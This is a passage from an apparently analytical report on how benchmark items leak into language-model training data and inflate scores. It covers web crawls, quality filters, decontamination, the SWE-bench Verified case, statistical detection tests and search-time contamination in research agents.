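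The capture step has the best evidence. Over three years of crawls, Common Crawl had pages for 95% of the MMLU questions that Bing could find, but for a much lower share of questions from benchmarks that quiz sites rarely copy. A developer who used a single crawl would have captured far less.

### Filters and exam-like pages

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) measures how much of a large pool of web text passes the filters used to build the DCLM-Baseline training set. Rule-based cleaning leaves 13% of the text, and removing duplicates and low-scoring pages then leaves 2.1% of the original pool. If test questions were typical web text, *b* would be around 2%.

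The chance that a public benchmark item ends up in training data is probably much higher for many benchmarks. Removing duplicates normally leaves one copy, so it reduces that chance less than the figure suggests. Quality classifiers also seem to favour pages that look like exams.

*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, tests this directly. The developers took 35 items from MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), turned each into a document that included its answer, and mixed them into 99,965 ordinary web documents. They then ranked all 100,000 with four quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would retain all of these items and make them about 20 times as common as in the raw data.

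The likely reason is the classifiers' training data. The DCLM classifier learned to pick out synthetic instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, both of which tend to have a short question and a direct answer. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which scores text for educational value, also ranked the items highly. The Gaperon team's classifier, trained on ratings of general quality, did not rank them noticeably higher.

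These documents contained only a question and its answer, whereas a real quiz page also has menus, advertisements and comments. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) argues that "educational" classifiers may partly reward a Wikipedia-like style, so an untidy exam page could score badly.

Searches of finished training sets suggest that many exam questions survive filtering. The Gaperon team found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose data includes DCLM, but for only 1% in its predecessor's training data. One quiz site in DCLM had much of MMLU's electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations. Some of the 24% are false matches, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and the two training sets differ in more than their classifiers. But Li and colleagues had found 29% of MMLU in Common Crawl,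 and a filter that removed 98% of those questions would have left far less than 24% of MMLU.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched samples of several training sets for 13-word sequences from 12 benchmarks. For nine of them, the share of items with a match was under 0.3% in every sample. The exceptions were MMLU and two benchmarks with reading passages, BoolQ and SciQ. Their matches were most common in FineWeb-Edu and came from shared passages, not leaked answers. A sample can miss items that the full training set contains, so these rates are too low to use as estimates of leakage.

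### What decontamination removes

The report on *K2-Horizon* gives an unusually detailed account of decontamination. The developers split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, if it has one, a passage. They look for eight-token sequences from the question in every training document and extend each match token by token. The match score weights rare sequences more heavily than common ones, and a short item has to match more closely than a long one. They delete the whole document if the score is at least 0.85.

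The developers removed 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, counting each pair of a document and a benchmark item as one match. About 172,000 scored 0.95 or higher, so most were near-exact copies. MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, made up 85% of the total. The developers conclude that contamination is rare, since 35 of the 37 datasets with any matches had them in at most 0.01% of their documents.

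However, a few hundred documents in a collection of billions could contain an entire benchmark, so a low share of documents doesn't mean a low share of the benchmark. The developers found 5,218 matches with GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, an average of about four per question, in 966 documents. Their table doesn't give the number of different questions matched.

The value of *d* also depends on which benchmarks a developer removes. The K2-Horizon team scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. For the rest, *d* is 100%. The Gaperon team removed nothing. It doubted that decontamination was in its interest when it would compare its models with others whose developers might not have decontaminated their data.

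Even for the 18 benchmarks, the K2-Horizon team's search misses paraphrases and translations, and the team's training data has plenty of text that could contain them. About three-quarters of the tokens the team kept from one large public web collection are rephrasings, translations into English, or question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from web pages. If one of those pages included a test question, the rewritten version could share no eight-token sequence with the original.

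### Routes that bypass open crawls

Developers also load datasets directly. Many train on a benchmark's official training questions, which is legitimate, but public collections sometimes include the test questions as well. The K2-Horizon report lists this as one way benchmark items get into training data, along with synthetic data built from benchmark problems.

Synthetic data is a large part of recent training sets. K2-Horizon's training set has about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, including solved mathematics problems that a model rewrote as study guides and dialogues. The developers' scan found the two highest contamination rates in collections largely written by language models, where a search of crawls alone would have missed the contaminated documents. The rates were 0.026% of documents in a set of reasoning examples and 0.017% in a set of texts generated from retrieved web pages.

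Licensed data is harder to assess because outsiders rarely know what an agreement covers. Under its deal with Reddit, for example, Google can access posts that Bing and the Wayback Machine can no longer crawl. Later training stages add more material, such as example conversations and automatically scored practice tasks. Developers of closed models seldom publish any of this.

No published study seems to have measured *r* for a closed model, so an auditor has to report results for a range of values. The table shows how wide that range can be.

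### SWE-bench Verified

A crawl search can greatly underestimate how much of a benchmark is public. Exact matching found almost none of SWE-bench's tasks in the crawls of early 2025, although every fix is in a public code repository. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version, in February 2026, partly because all the models it tested had been trained on some of the tasks.

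To check for this, OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each task's description, tests and official fix, and could change its approach over 15 turns to draw out details. A second model judged how much new information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another check confirmed that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

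OpenAI published one example for each model, and some are stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.2 received part of the description, and a good programmer could guess its fix, an early exit when a username or password is missing. Claude quoted a comment word for word, but the fix deletes that comment, so the comment was already in the code that a model receives with the task. Gemini's answer, on the line-break bug described earlier, is the most convincing because Gemini received only the task ID. Even so, the answer may come from the repository rather than the benchmark, since the ID includes the number of the pull request (the proposed change that contained the fix).

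The effect on scores is clearer. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details, such as a particular function name, that a model would have to guess or already know. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Prior exposure plausibly explains many of these solutions, though OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had seen.

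The K2-Horizon report describes a way such fixes could reach a model without a web crawl. Its developers rebuild pull requests from a public archive of GitHub activity and store each one with its discussion and the code before and after the change. They keep merged requests that change one to 15 files and mention at most one issue, criteria that many SWE-bench fixes would meet. SWE-bench is not among the benchmarks they removed, although they report SWE-bench Verified scores for their small models. They may have excluded those repositories in another step, so this does not show that K2-Horizon was trained on the fixes.

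For SWE-bench, *a* × *b* × *d* could therefore be close to zero while *r* is close to one. If other routes supplied 90% of the tasks, 450 of the 500 would be in the training data even if a search of every crawl found none of them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It found fewer and milder signs of leakage there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

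### Testing the model itself

Tests on a model are a useful separate check because they don't depend on how an item reached the training data. The simplest is verbatim completion, in which an auditor gives the model the start of a question and asks it to continue. If the wording is hard to guess, an exact continuation is strong evidence that the model trained on the question. Failure to continue it is much weaker evidence that the model did not, because it may have trained on the question without memorizing it.

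Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test based on the order of a benchmark's questions. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the benchmark has no reason to find the published order more probable than a shuffled one. The auditor asks the model for the probability of the whole file in its published order and in *m* random orders, then calculates

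(number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If the model assigns none of 99 shuffled orders a higher probability than the published order, the p-value is 0.01. A model that had not seen the file would produce a p-value that low only 1% of the time. A faster version of the test splits the file into sections and compares the probability of each section's published order with the average for its shuffled orders.

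Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each included between one and 100 times. Their leakage test detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. It found little evidence of leakage in four public models.

That result is weak evidence about questions scattered across quiz sites, because the test detects only files in which many questions appear in the published order. The test also requires the model's probabilities, which many closed models do not provide.

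*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged nearly all the open models it tried. Some of these results may be false positives. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each passage. If the published file keeps each passage's questions together, a model could assign that order a higher probability without having been trained on the file.

A canary string is a unique marker that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can search for the string and remove the files from their training data, and a model that reproduces it has probably trained on those files. Removal depends on developers' cooperation, as *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out. Few benchmarks have a canary string, and *Excess Separability* (2026) lists ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU among those without one.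 Someone who copies a single question to another site also tends to leave out the marker.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) uses the same marker in its public repository and on every item of its private test set. If a model reproduces the marker, the benchmark's makers attribute this to the public repository, and conclude that the private set leaked only if the model's developers never had access to that repository. But it is hard to show that a developer never had access to a public page. Separate markers for the public and private items would avoid the problem.

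### How reliable the statistical tests are

Other tests look for small differences in how a model responds to seen and unseen text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) evaluated three such tests on 25 models whose training data was at least partly known. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct.

The methods failed in different ways. LLM Dataset Inference compares a suspect dataset with a similar one that the model has not seen. It did well when the two were truly alike, but it could report a difference in style as exposure. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison text, but a benchmark is too small to train a good generator. CoDeC measures whether showing the model other items from the same dataset lowers the model's confidence. In the tests on small samples of known data, it flagged every dataset, including those the model had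 not trained on.

A negative result may therefore mean only that the test was weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest leaked share that a test would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate:

2.49 / (*e* × √*m*)

Here *m* is the number of items tested, and *e* is the difference between the average test scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. With 1,000 items, the smallest detectable share is 16% if *e* is 0.5 and 79% if *e* is 0.1. In the benchmark with 400 public items, a test with an *e* of 0.1 would probably find nothing even if all of them had leaked.

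The formula is only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues found that sample sizes calculated with it did not achieve the predicted detection rate in any of their nine most carefully controlled cases. They also found that verbatim copies were easier to detect than paraphrases.

Published results suggest that *e* can be very low. *Excess Separability* cites a method that uses a model's internal activity to tell seen from unseen text. Given one text of each kind, the method picked the seen one 54% of the time if the model had seen it once and 52% if it had seen it twice, compared with 50% for guessing. If the method's outputs are roughly normally distributed, these rates correspond to an *e* of about 0.14 and 0.07. With 1,000 items, the test would need a leaked share of 55% to detect the leak reliably in the first case, and it could not reliably detect even a complete leak in the second.

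### When leaked items raise scores

The largest estimates of inflation come from *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), in which Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues searched two training sets for items from 13 benchmarks. They subtracted each model's score on the unmatched items from its score on the whole benchmark. If the matched and unmatched items are equally hard, the difference is the inflation *c*(*q* − *p*) defined at the start.

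For the largest model, Llama 1 with 65 billion parameters, the estimate was 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 18 on the programming benchmark HumanEval. It was at least ten points on HellaSwag, MMLU and the physical common sense test PIQA. Estimates for the smaller Pythia models were mostly between two and eight points. On two other commonsense benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, there was no measurable gain even though up to about half the items matched.

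Singh and colleagues report that a single occurrence in the training data can matter, and that searches for sequences longer than eight tokens miss many relevant cases. However, for each model and benchmark, they chose the matching threshold that gave the most statistically significant gap. This favours thresholds at which the gap is large by chance or because the matched items are easier, so some of their estimates are probably too high.

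Experiments that add test questions to training data on purpose avoid the problem of difficulty. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to ten copies, the models scored close to those trained without any, but at about 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorized the text without learning the mathematics. Training for longer on new text weakened the effect.

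The test set made up a far larger share of the training data in these experiments than it would in accidental leakage. It is about 1.4 million tokens long, and the largest model, with 344 million parameters, trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of its data. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on about 22 trillion tokens each, and 2% of that would be about 440 billion. However, large models memorize text after fewer repetitions. MATH also requires a written solution, whereas several of Singh and colleagues' benchmarks only require choosing an answer, for which a partial memory may be enough.

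The Gaperon team tested the effect of adding benchmark questions late in training. Its model needed a mix with 16% benchmark data to match the average score of Qwen 2 7B, a strong model of similar size, and never reached perfect accuracy. The same training raised scores by up to 17 points on CareQA, a medical benchmark that was not in the mix, so some of the gain came from learning the subject or the format rather than memorizing answers.

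The team also compared ordinary models' scores on matched and unmatched items. OLMo 2 7B scored 6.2 points higher on MMLU questions that were in its training data than on the rest. Mistral 7B's gap was 5.4 points and Llama 3.1 8B's was 8.4, although the search covered only OLMo 2's data. Either the matched questions were easier or all these models had seen them. On HellaSwag items from WikiHow, OLMo 2 1B scored 4.3 points higher on the matched items, while the other models scored between 0.5 and 2.6 points higher. The difference of roughly two to four points is a better estimate of what OLMo 2 gained from leakage than the full 4.3-point gap.

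### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web may find a public answer during the test, even if the answer wasn't in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured this with Tongyi Deep Research, an AI agent that searches and reads web pages over many turns. They used another model to check whether the pages the agent retrieved revealed the answer, then recorded whether the agent's answer was right before and after it retrieved such a page. The shares in the table are new calculations from their counts.

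| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found online | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24% | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 8% | 18% | 82% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3% | 0% | 80% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 3% | 8% | 90% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical questions | 149 | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 1% | 8% | 48% |

The "before" figures are low partly because a turn without an answer counts as wrong. The effect on the total score is therefore much smaller than the jump suggests. On MedMCQA, the agent's score falls from about 87% to 85% when the questions whose answers it found are left out.

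Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam. That seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions for which no search returned a suspicious address, such as a dataset host. But the agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points to its score.

How often an agent finds answers depends heavily on its search tool. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60. Step Deep Research did so for nine, and Valyu, which seems to search curated medical sources, for none. Gemini gained little from this, scoring 97% without web search and 99% with it. But on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from articles in the medical database PubMed, Valyu's leakage rate was 78%.

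Leakage of this kind does not always happen. *Agent2World* (2025) checked every page its search agent retrieved for 50 programming tasks and found no ten-token sequence shared with the solutions. Exact matching could have missed a reworded solution, but the tasks were also much less widely copied than medical exam questions.

### Whether the public share is a bound

The training share can be lower than the public share. A model could have trained on none of the 400 public items if no crawl captured them in time, or if filters and decontamination removed them all.

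The share of items in the training data can also be higher than the public share. A benchmark behind a free login is not publicly retrievable, but a developer can download the file and train on all 1,000 items. Testing a closed model through an online service also sends it the questions, which the developer could keep. The public share is an upper bound only if the auditor can rule out every such route for the 600 private items.

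The public share sets an upper limit on leakage from answers found during a test, provided that the agent can reach only the public web and the auditor measures the share at the time of the test. The model's data cutoff is irrelevant here, because a page that appeared the day before the test matters as much as one that has been online for ten years.
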